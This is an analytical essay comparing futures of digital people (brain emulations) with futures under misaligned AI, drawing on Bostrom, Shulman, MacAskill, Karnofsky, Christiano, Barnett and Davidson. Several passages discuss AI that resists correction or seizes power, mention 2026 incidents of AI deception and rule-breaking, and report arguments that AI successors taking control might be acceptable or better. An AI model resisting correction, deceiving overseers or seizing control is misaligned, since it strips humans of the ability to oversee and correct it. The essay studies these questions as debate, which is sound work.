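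That choice would matter less if the developers later edited the result. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that combines the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. The company tests her by tricking her into thinking she has escaped. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her brain. It makes her feel fear or stress whenever she has unwanted thoughts, and trains her to avoid reflecting on her own values. By the time customers can use her, she has gone through about ten million subjective years of this.

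Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human this way would be grossly wrong, and that developers should delay creating minds like Emma until they can avoid such treatment. Her story also weakens the main argument for emulation, that an emulation starts with human values, because Emma ends up with the values her makers chose.

Editing could be dangerous even with consent. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that people may change their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and then no longer want to change back. For example, someone might make their loyalty to a party unshakeable. If there are exact copies of a person, an attacker could also experiment on one until some form of manipulation worked, then use it on all the others.

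One suggested safeguard for digital people is to let an earlier saved version of the person observe the effects of a change and veto it. This would work well for a month's trial of a new personality, but over centuries it would give a younger self permanent power over an older and perhaps wiser one.

These protections would mean little if a server's owner could ignore them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold a digital mind, including private computers. A digital mind could serve as an inspector, searching the machine, reporting any crime and then discarding its memories of everything else. But better encryption might make some abuses easier to hide. Security would also matter more than it does today, since an invader who hacked a digital population could take over its work without damaging the machines.

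Bostrom and Shulman would forbid anyone to put an AI to work without its informed consent, if it is able to consent. They don't think consent is enough, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to terrible conditions and then copy itself into an enormous underclass. So they also say nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

### Votes and payments when minds can multiply

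In an election where 60 million people support one party and 40 million support another, a supporter of the smaller party could make 20,000,001 copies of himself before polling day. If they all voted as he does, his party would win by one vote. Several rules could prevent this, but each has a drawback.

| Rule | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy has a full vote | The smaller party wins | Elections go to whoever can afford the most copies |
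| Copies share the original's vote | The larger party wins | Each copy has about one twenty-millionth of a vote, even after growing into a different person |
| Everyone needs a permit to make copies | Depends on who gets permits | The government could favour its own supporters |
| Only biological humans vote | The larger party wins | Most of the population might have no say |

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) proposes testing such rules by asking what humans would accept if they could multiply as easily as digital people. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit births or require parents to put up money for each child. Vote-sharing passes this test fairly well, but it deals only with copies. Somebody could still design a million different minds that all supported the same party,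 so society would also need rules about creating new minds.

Welfare payments raise the same problem. A government that divides $80 trillion equally among eight billion people can give each of them $10,000 a year. If digital minds increase the population to 800 billion, each gets $100, which might be enough for a digital mind but would leave a biological human to starve.

Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone. Digital minds might get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, which could still make every human extremely rich. To protect this arrangement when humans are a tiny minority, they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it.

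They recognise that designing minds to agree with their makers may be wrong, and that many people would object to doing it to children. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a mild respect for humans need not interfere with the rest of its life. But a dictator could use the same method. MacAskill notes that a ruler who could design his subjects to support him would not need to watch them. He also worries that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views, which they could not do if their elders chose those views for them.

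Another criticism of *Propositions* is that it relies too heavily on human ideas. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* compares it to adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where the declaration's basic concepts no longer apply. This objection is stronger for AI built from scratch than for copied humans, who would at least begin with human needs and fears.

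### Levers over AI

Developers can try to give an AI good values or to make it correctable, so that it lets people change it or switch it off. The two aims can conflict.

| | Training gives the AI good values | Training gives the AI bad values |
|---|---|---|
| The AI accepts correction | Its controllers can keep those values or replace them with worse ones | People can fix it if they notice the problem |
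| The AI resists correction | Its good values survive bad controllers | Nobody can fix it, and it may try to take over |

Since developers can't yet tell which case they are in, making AI correctable looks like the safer aim for now. But if they succeed, the AI's long-run values will depend on who controls it.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill supports work on correctability but also wants more attention to values. Leaders will probably rely on AI for advice, and he would rather they had advisers of good character than yes-men. Ideally, he would like AI to be uncertain about ethics and to aim at whatever is really good. An AI that reasons about ethics in a slightly faulty way might find its mistakes, whereas one with slightly faulty values would be more likely to protect those values. He doubts that companies will build such systems, because they want predictable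 models and want to avoid controversy.

Some AI companies publish the values and behaviour they want their models to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. If AI character becomes "the personality of most of the world's workforce", as MacAskill puts it in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a few people editing one of these documents could affect billions of workers. But the documents affect a model only through training, which can instil something different from what they describe. Outsiders can read and criticise a published document, but they can't tell from it whether the model turned out as the developers intended.

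All these ways to shape long-run values work best before AI can overpower people. A misaligned AI that had already won would have good reason to stop humans from revising its aims. This is why Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that the other issues he lists, including rights for digital minds, seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity. Digital people, in contrast, might keep debating their values after they took the lead, and biological humans could take part if the digital people let them.

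MacAskill thinks training could do some good even if it failed to prevent a takeover. An AI that cared somewhat about people might seize power without violence, use only the resources beyond the solar system and leave people to govern Earth. It might also build a civilisation that humans would consider fairly good.

An AI that takes over might still care somewhat about people, but the AIs that take over are unlikely to be typical. If half of 100 possible AI systems cared somewhat about people, and 5 per cent of those would take over compared with 20 per cent of the others, there would be 2.5 takeovers by caring systems and ten by uncaring ones. Only a fifth of takeovers would then involve an AI that cared about people, and even those AIs might care in a distorted way. Work on AI values may therefore do more good in worlds where people stay in control.

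MacAskill has another proposal that doesn't depend on AI caring about people. He would train AI to be very averse to risk, pay it for its work and create institutions that let humans make credible contracts with it. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of seizing 100 units of resources can expect 20 on average, so if it were indifferent to risk it would refuse a guaranteed payment of five. But if it valued resources by their square root, the gamble would be worth 0.2 × √100 = 2 to it and the payment √5, or about 2.24, so it would take the payment. Training would still have to instil that attitude to risk, and the AI would have to believe that people would pay. If both conditions held, the deal would give people more time to correct the AI's other aims.

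### Caution or competition

Before anyone builds such systems, people have to decide whether to worry more about how it happens or about who does it. Karnofsky calls these two outlooks the "caution" and "competition" frames in *How to make the best of the most important century?*

People who take the caution frame see haste as the greatest danger. They favour building trust between major powers, discouraging heavy investment in AI and asking laboratories to think carefully before they publish or scale up their research. People who take the competition frame care most about which government or company leads. They favour speeding up AI in less authoritarian countries, or helping laboratories whose leaders seem likely to make wise decisions.

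Karnofsky takes both competition and the risk of an impersonal disaster seriously, but he expects people to overrate competition because helping the good side win is more exciting than avoiding a disaster and can be very profitable. People are also too confident that they know who the good side is. On Cold Takes, he suggests trusting those willing to risk their own lead for everybody's safety.

Much of the disagreement comes down to how hard people think alignment is. As an illustration, give a future under a good leader a score of 100, a future under a bad leader 40 and a future under misaligned AI zero. A country that races has a 70 per cent chance of putting a good leader in charge. If it goes carefully, this falls to 50 per cent, but the risk of misalignment halves. If racing carries a misalignment risk of *p*, the expected scores are:

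Racing: (1 − *p*) × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) = 82 × (1 − *p*)

Going carefully: (1 − *p*/2) × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 70 × (1 − *p*/2)

| Risk of misalignment when racing | Score for racing | Score for going carefully |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.9 | 68.3 |
| 25% | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| 50% | 41.0 | 52.5 |
| 95% | 4.1 | 36.8 |

On these invented numbers, caution becomes the better choice once the risk exceeds about 26 per cent. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, and others put it above 95 per cent. People who disagree this much could easily favour opposite policies even if they wanted the same future.

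The case for caution depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk, as well as on difficulty. If going carefully cut a 50 per cent risk only to 45 per cent, it would score 38.5, slightly less than racing.

The two frames can also support the same action. A cautious person might want one country to move quickly now, so that it has a large enough lead to slow down later. Karnofsky thinks some things would help in either case, such as alignment research and governments with better values.

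### The long reflection

Karnofsky's best outcome is what Ord calls the long reflection, a sustained period in which people would decide together on their long-term goals before doing anything irreversible. He ranks a negotiated division of power below that, then adversarial technological maturity, and misaligned AI last.

It is unclear who would take part in the reflection. Bostrom and Shulman want a broad range of views to have some influence, including religious ones, and think even past generations may deserve consideration. Digital people would create a harder problem, because if they took part as equals, someone could create thousands of them to win the argument. Waiting until the reflection was over to create any would avoid this, but biological humans would then settle digital people's future without them.

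Somebody would also have to stop people from leaving the reflection early to settle space or build forbidden AI. An authority strong enough to do this everywhere could make its own rule permanent. MacAskill sees a similar danger in letting a single country or project manage the arrival of superintelligence, and prefers plans that divide power within that country or project.

One way to limit the danger is to give laws an expiry date. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law should lapse after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements whose temporary status helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. For digital people running at 100 times human speed, 19 calendar years would feel like 1,900. If the law counted their subjective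 years instead, it would expire after about ten calendar weeks.

The delay might not be stable either, since each country would gain by secretly continuing its research. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because leaders already in power have a lot to lose from extremely rapid change, and because countries would probably catch each other cheating. Early detection would matter a great deal, because if AI research capacity doubled every two months, six months of unnoticed cheating would give an eightfold lead, but half a month would give only about 19 per cent. Power stations and chip factories are hard to hide, but MacAskill concedes that limits on software would be hard to enforce.

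Countries might need to postpone only the choices that would be hardest to undo, such as who owns other star systems, rather than pause completely. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. This requirement might attract little opposition now, because few politicians expect it to matter soon.

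### Improving the futures that humanity survives

MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that people should not leave all these questions to future AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human decisions would not speed up to match. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

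An aligned superintelligence could help with decisions about long-run values, but some of those decisions would come before it existed. Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a country that had already built superintelligence would have much less reason to bargain.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, two of which he wrote with Moorhouse, argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be as valuable as making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, its future would be 10 per cent as good as the best possible one. The expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, and so would improving the surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't show which would be easier to achieve.

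It also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left them out of the series to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely. This matters for value-shaping because making a bad civilisation more likely to survive could do harm.

Part of their case rests on a model in which a very good future requires success on several separate questions, such as digital rights and the ownership of space. If there are five questions, each with an even chance of going well, and all must go well, the chance of success is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If a single decision-maker is equally likely to get all five right or all five wrong, the chance is 50 per cent. MacAskill accepts the uncomfortable implication that one decision-maker could be better than many, even if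 that decision-maker were somewhat worse on each question.

He then gives reasons not to seek power on this basis. People may misjudge who is responsible enough to hold power, especially if they choose themselves, and trying to win power for one's own values invites conflict. The model's assumptions are also doubtful. Failure on one question might spoil only part of the future, and a single ruler could be good on some questions and terrible on others. MacAskill also thinks that people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

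*Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future will be. Most of that reduction would come from events other than extinction or AI takeover, such as the rise of a dominant country. The estimate is a personal judgement and assumes a good chance of AGI within the century.

MacAskill argued that the present era is very unlikely to be especially influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of influence was ambiguous and criticised both of his arguments. Rejecting those arguments doesn't show that present choices will last, so the question remains open.

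### Whether early choices about digital minds would last

Early choices about digital minds are more likely to last than most laws, because they could determine who can change them later. If digital minds could vote and soon became a large majority, nobody could take the vote away without their agreement. If humans owned digital minds instead, the owners would grow used to the profits and might refuse to give them up.

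Slave owners also had much to lose, and abolitionists still defeated them. But enslaved people could resist and describe what was happening to them. MacAskill expects companies to train AI not to ask for rights, which would remove one of the main pressures for reform. Emulations of particular people might be harder to silence, unless they were edited as thoroughly as Emma was.

Karnofsky suggests that ethical attitudes may change more slowly than technology, so a society that treated animals well before a period of explosive progress might still treat them well afterwards. The same could be true of digital minds. But he doubts that anybody can yet say with confidence which digital minds should have rights. MacAskill is also unsure what a good society of humans and digital minds would look like. He thinks early decisions about space are quite a bit more likely to become permanent than early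 decisions about digital rights.

This uncertainty is a reason to prefer laws that expire unless people renew them, though an expiry date does little if a new majority controls the renewal. Protecting digital minds from abuse would be easier to revise than giving each copy a vote, since protection alone wouldn't give them control of the government. Bostrom and Shulman also propose saving copies of early AI systems so that society can compensate them later, once it is safe. That would leave more time to decide what the systems deserve, if somebody kept the files and later generations were willing to compensate the systems.

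## Whether a world of digital people would be better than one of misaligned AI

Karnofsky lists four ways in which humans could lose or hand over the lead in *How to make the best of the most important century?* From worst to best, they are:

1. Misaligned AI: AI systems push aside or wipe out humans and whatever humans value.
2. Adversarial technological maturity: rival groups with digital people or obedient AI race or fight for control.
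3. Negotiation and governance: countries agree beforehand how to share the future. For example, each country or person might get the right to create a certain number of digital people, with human rights protections, in one region of space.
4. Reflection: the world puts off every irreversible step until people have decided together what they want.

Digital people could appear in any of the last three, so the list doesn't compare them directly with misaligned AI. It also ranks the outcomes without showing how far apart they are. Karnofsky says in a footnote that the order isn't absolute, because a struggle between rivals could turn out worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering. That exception deserves more than a footnote, because someone who controlled a digital world could hurt far more people than any past tyrant, and for much longer.

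### The argument for digital people

The case for preferring digital people needs roughly three premises:

1. Digital people would be conscious, whereas misaligned AIs might feel nothing.
2. Digital people would keep human values.
3. Human values lead to better futures than the aims of misaligned AIs.
4. So a world of digital people would probably be better.

The first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because consciousness raises the stakes without making the outcome good. A galaxy of miserable people would have negative value, so it could be worse than a galaxy of unconscious machines, which may have no value. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two premises.

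### Whether misaligned AI would be conscious

The arguments that digital people would be conscious apply only to accurate copies of human brains. For AI built from scratch, the best evidence of expert opinion comes from two surveys. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a much larger group of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and a representative sample of American adults.

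| | Caviola and Saad's experts | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 67 | 582 | 825 |
| Date of survey | February–March 2025 | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Median chance that such a system exists around the time of the survey | 4.5% (by 2025) | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance by the early 2030s | 20% (by 2030) | 25% (by 2034) | 30% (by 2034) |
| Median chance by 2100 | 65% | 70% | 60% |

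The similarity between the groups' answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The AI researchers are a broader group, but publishing at an AI conference doesn't require expertise on consciousness. The researchers also disagreed widely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will never have experiences was 10 per cent, but the mean was about 29 per cent because some of them thought it very likely that AI never would.

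The respondents were also forecasting whether anybody will create a conscious system, not whether the systems that took over would be conscious. Dreksler and colleagues came closer to that second question when they asked whether AI would need subjective experience to do several demanding jobs at a human level, including those of a therapist, a judge and an author of complex books. Most of the public thought it would for all three, but most AI researchers didn't think so for any job on the list. If the researchers are right, an AI could run the world without feeling anything.

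Caviola and Saad's experts thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, although they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. That gives digital people an advantage on the first premise, but not a decisive one. The experts disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives overall, but leaned slightly towards yes because developers might design for well-being and the minds might be able to improve themselves. Their reasons for doubt included neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

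### When an AI would make a good successor

An AI could be conscious and still do terrible things with the universe. Christiano stressed this point in a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed. He thought that an AI's preferences would matter far more to the long-run future than its experiences. He worried that compassionate people would start by arguing that humans should care about an AI's welfare, and then mistakenly conclude that humans should be glad of whatever it chose to do.

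Many people expect to feel about AI descendants the way parents feel about children who grow up different from them. Christiano replied that AI might just as well resemble a company, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising profit or some strange remnant of it. It is far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and proposed a test. An AI passes if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the obedient AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover about a quarter of the value that people would lose by failing at alignment, but added that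 more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

In one of his deliberately far-fetched examples, people simulate a planet like Earth until a civilisation evolves there, then test whether its members would hand over control to strangers in the same position. If they would, people give them the real world. If every kind civilisation did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would have to risk extinction by building an AI it couldn't control. One reader objected that predicting how aliens would behave with real power may be about as hard as alignment itself. The example is still useful because the simulated civilisation might deserve to take over despite having no human ancestors.

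### What it takes to keep human values

A heavily edited copy of a person creates the opposite problem. Suppose a hospital company copies a nurse. It removes the copy's boredom so that she can work every night, then her grief for patients who die, then her wish for friends. Finally, it makes her care about the company's profits more than anything else, though she still remembers her childhood and tells the same jokes.

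The nurse's digital copy can be compared with an AI that was never a particular person, but learned from human writing and turned out honest, curious and concerned about whether patients recover. Most patients would rather have the AI in charge of the hospital, even though the copy is a digital person by origin and the AI counts as misaligned if its makers intended something else.

| Successor | Began as a human mind? | Cares about what most people care about? | Would people approve after careful thought? |
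|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copy of a kind person | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Unedited copy of a tyrant | Yes | Only in part | No |
| The edited nurse | Yes | No | No |
| The AI that cares about patients | No | Largely | Possibly |
| Christiano's simulated civilisation | No | Perhaps | Possibly |

A successor's origin is useful mainly as evidence of its values. A fresh copy of a kind person has that person's values without anybody having to write them down or train them in, which is an advantage over AI. Each edit to the copy weakens this evidence, until it is very weak. Some people care about human descent for its own sake, but digital people may not satisfy them either, since a simulated brain isn't a member of the biological species.

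The nurse's copy resembles a human in memory and humour, while the AI resembles one in what it wants. Resemblance in wants is much more important for the long-run future.

Endorsement looks like the best of the three tests, but its value depends on who endorses the successor and when. The edited nurse may fully approve of herself because the company gave her the values she judges by, though her original might have refused the edits. Christiano feared that companies would soon be able to make AI systems so good at winning sympathy that anyone who doubted a profit-maximising AI would look like a monster. Approval should therefore come before the handover, from people whom the successor hasn't charmed or altered, though even they may disagree.

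By that standard, the second premise is true if digital people remain mostly unmodified, but it becomes doubtful if employers edit them or competition reshapes their society.

It is also unclear how often training on human writing would produce an AI like the one in the hospital. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, expects misaligned AIs to have preferences similar, but not identical, to those in the writing they learn from. He rejects the usual picture of an AI with a random aim such as making paperclips. But he grants that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty that an AI could learn.

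### Barnett's utilitarian case

Barnett uses this point in a broader argument about total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, no matter whose it is. A total utilitarian has no reason to prefer human welfare to AI welfare, and would favor whichever successor created more of it. Barnett thinks it is unclear which one would.

Barnett argues that consciousness is probably not rare. Humans and octopuses both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. A misaligned AI could therefore be conscious, and might enjoy achieving aims that look pointless to others. He compares an AI's wish for a paperclip with a person's wish for a luxury watch, because satisfying either wish might matter even though neither object matters much.

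He also doubts that humans would do much for total welfare, since few are utilitarians. They mostly create other conscious beings for some further purpose, such as farming animals for food, and they would rather keep a forest natural than replace it with computers running happy minds. He expects people with obedient AI to spend most of their resources on their own comfort. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would then depend mainly on what was cheapest, as it would if misaligned AIs were in charge.

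A commenter called Ryan, who works on preventing AI takeover, thinks this view is wrong about where value would come from. He expects most of the welfare in any good future to come from people who deliberately try to create good lives, because they could produce it far more efficiently than an economy aimed at something else. Suppose that of every 100 units of resources, 99 go to ordinary consumption and produce one unit of welfare each, for a total of 99, while the remaining unit goes to altruists and produces 1,000. On his view, the most important question is whether the leading minds include some who care about others, and he expects thoughtful humans to agree with him more than AIs would.

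Barnett replies that happiness is worth just as much when somebody pursues it selfishly. He adds that a small number of rich humans might experience less total welfare than a vast population of poorer AIs. This second point is a good objection to a future in which a few billion biological humans own everything, but a much weaker one to a future of digital people, who could become as numerous as the AIs.

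Another commenter, Rohin, offered a simple model in which a million possible sets of values fit within human moral concepts. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism, and each gets equal weight. A misaligned AI holds *S* sets picked at random from the million.

- If humans keep control, utilitarianism gets 1/1,000 of the weight.
- If the AI takes over, there is a chance of *S*/1,000,000 that utilitarianism is among its values, and in that case it gets 1/*S* of the weight. Its expected weight is *S*/1,000,000 × 1/*S*, or 1/1,000,000.

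By utilitarian standards, human control looks a thousand times better than control by misaligned AI, even though hardly any humans in the model are utilitarians. The same calculation applies to any other values that some humans already hold.

Barnett asked in reply whether people should worry as much about their grandchildren, since nobody knows what the next generation will value either. He noted that utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 years ago. Rohin would be sorry if later generations came to glorify war and slavery, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with AIs because he shares more of his background with the humans.

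The size of the advantage Rohin gives human control depends on the assumption that the AI's values are drawn at random, which Barnett disputes. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the AI acquired humanity's whole range of values from its training, the expected weight of utilitarianism under AI control would be about 1/10,000, and human control would be ten times better rather than a thousand. Barnett's evidence narrows the gap, but it would close it only if training passed on human values about as reliably as copying a brain does, and he gives no reason to expect that.

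### Whether human takeover could be worse

The premise that human values lead to better futures looks weakest when one person is in control. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a human who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls his paper a rough note.

He starts with how each kind of mind forms. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty whenever these were advantageous, and everyday life still does. Developers reward AI for behaving kindly and can watch it far more closely than anyone watches a person. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does.

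However, the minds that take over the world aren't average ones, so a group with better values on average can still produce worse conquerors if its values vary more. Suppose we score possible rulers on their values. Half of the humans score 4 and half score 6, for an average of 5. Of the AIs, 80 per cent score 8 and 20 per cent score 1, for an average of 6.6. If only those scoring below 5 would seize power, the human conquerors would score 4 and the AI conquerors would score 1.

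Davidson considers this problem but thinks it is smaller than it appears. He argues that whether an AI seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it accepts correction and respects rules. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient but still give it decent aims. If good and bad AIs in the example were equally likely to rebel, those that took over would still average 6.6. Like MacAskill, he expects people who seize power to be worse than average, and he thinks an AI is much less likely to be sadistic or vengeful. He also expects an AI ruler to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

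The incidents of 2026, which included deception as well as rule-breaking, count against Davidson's claim that present-day AI is "really nice and ethical". Davidson himself expects training to rely less on teaching AI to be kind and more on tasks that a computer marks automatically. That could instil drives such as a dislike of seeing the clock show that a task is running late. An AI with such drives might waste most of the universe, even if it meant no harm.

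Readers raised further objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One expected that the more complex an AI system is, the harder the accidental goals it gets from training will be for people to understand, though he admitted that this was an intuition. He also thought an AI conqueror much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because most of what people want beyond food and safety, including the wish to be feared, involves other people.

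Another reader replied that a ruler with enough power could replace people with AI companions who were funnier, braver and more attractive, and that human survival under such a ruler might not be much better than extinction. The first reader answered that a terrible world can still improve if there are people in it, whereas extinction is final. This is a strong reply unless the ruler has made the society impossible to change.

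The discussion also suggested comparing worlds where alignment could easily have gone either way, since those are mainly where extra work on alignment makes a difference. An AI from a world where alignment only just failed may keep much of what its makers wanted, so it could be a better ruler than misaligned AIs in general.

Davidson's argument shows that we should not rank misaligned AI below every human-led future. But he compares an AI with one human who has seized power, not with a society in which many digital people have rights and some say in government. His argument gives us reason to think the worst digital worlds would be worse, but not that they are more likely.

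### People who would welcome AI successors

Some people would accept AI successors without being sure they would be better than humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that favouring human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He respects the freedom of many humans he strongly disagrees with, and would extend the same respect to an advanced AI. One of his commenters names the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the AI researcher Joscha Bach and Hanson as thinkers who don't seem to mind which species leads.

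Respecting an AI's freedom is a much smaller commitment than letting it take away everyone else's freedom. Barnett would not let a human whose values he disliked rule the galaxy just because that human had rights. His argument is a stronger case for thinking that AIs might deserve protection than for being content to let them take control.

One of Christiano's readers went further and said he could be happy even with an AI that turned everything into paperclips, because it would at least leave a permanent mark on the universe. He thought human descendants in a million years would probably have values just as strange to him. Someone replied that modern houses might baffle a cave-dweller but meet his wish for shelter better than a cave did. A later society can look very different because its people have found better ways to pursue the same values, or because they have abandoned those values.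 Digital people could change in either way, so the comparison is somewhat reassuring but doesn't guarantee that they would keep human values.

An essay in Forethought's newsletter makes a more careful case for handing the future to AIs that aim at whatever is really good. It argues that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and that the future will probably fall far short of its potential by default, so the AIs would only have to do better than that. It also suggests a compromise in which present-day values govern nearby space while AIs create as much value as possible further away. Because the argument is about AIs that people have chosen for their aims, it gives little support to AIs that seize power with aims nobody chose.

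The most practical objection to welcoming misaligned AI is that people could hand over power later. A society of digital people that came to admire some AI could still put it in charge, while a misaligned AI would be unlikely to hand power back. Barnett replies that this option is valuable only to those who already trust human judgement, and that waiting does harm because people die in the meantime. He is right about the harm, but the option has value as long as humans would sometimes use it well, even if they aren't special.

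### How the answer changes with what counts

Invented values can show how good the chances have to be. Let a good digital world be worth 1, a dystopian one −0.5 and misaligned AI 0. If the chance of the good world is *p*, a future of digital people has an expected value of:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−0.5) = 1.5*p* − 0.5

This is above zero only if *p* is more than one third. If misaligned AI is worth 0.2 instead, 1.5*p* has to exceed 0.7, so the threshold rises to about 47 per cent. A value of 0.2 could come from a 40 per cent chance that the AIs are conscious and have lives half as good as those in the good digital world, with nothing of value otherwise. If the dystopia is worth −2 and misaligned AI is worth 0, the threshold is two thirds.

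The values in the next table depend on what a person thinks matters. Zero represents an empty universe for those who count welfare or suffering, and death for those who count only people alive now.

| What counts | Good digital world | Dystopian digital world | Misaligned AI | Chance of the good world needed to prefer digital people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, if the AIs feel nothing | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 33% |
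| Total welfare, if the AIs are fairly content | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 47% |
| People alive now, if the AIs kill them | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | Any chance will do |
| People alive now, if the AIs leave them in comfort | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 56% |
| Suffering alone, if the AIs feel nothing | −0.05 | −1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Suffering alone, if the AIs create minds that suffer | −0.05 | −1 | −0.3 | 74% |

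For people alive now, which world is better depends almost entirely on whether the AI would kill them. The table assumes that most of them would rather live in a dystopia than die, which may be false for the worst dystopias. It also assumes that they would benefit from a good digital world. Anyone who doubts that a copy is the same person would expect to benefit only if digital people treated biological humans well.

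Barnett thinks that alignment is clearly valuable but that delaying AI has a serious downside, because advanced AI could make people rich and extend their lives. He suggests that delay probably does more harm than good if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three. That figure comes from a model by the economist Chad Jones and depends on the assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If the benefit of extra wealth falls off faster, the acceptable risk in the model is much lower, unless AI also greatly reduces deaths from other causes.

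People who care above all about preventing suffering have the strongest reasons to doubt that digital people are better. Even a happy society of trillions would contain some pain, and a sadistic ruler could create an enormous amount, while a galaxy of unconscious machines would contain none. But an AI that was indifferent to suffering might still create workers that could suffer, if that were an efficient way to control them. One of Barnett's commenters doubts that clever minds would need pain to guide them, but thinks that fear and stress might be useful to them. Since nobody knows which kind of AI would take over, people focused on preventing suffering can't simply prefer misaligned AI, and have more reason to work against cruelty in both futures.

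The thresholds also depend on a dystopia never improving. Suppose a bad digital world had a 30 per cent chance of becoming a good one early enough that almost all of its history would be good. Its expected value would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5), or −0.05. With misaligned AI at 0, digital people would then be preferable if the chance of a good start were above about 5 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. With misaligned AI at 0.2, the threshold would be about 24 per cent instead of 47 per cent. For anyone who counts total welfare, the chance of recovering from a bad start may therefore matter as much as the chance of a good one.
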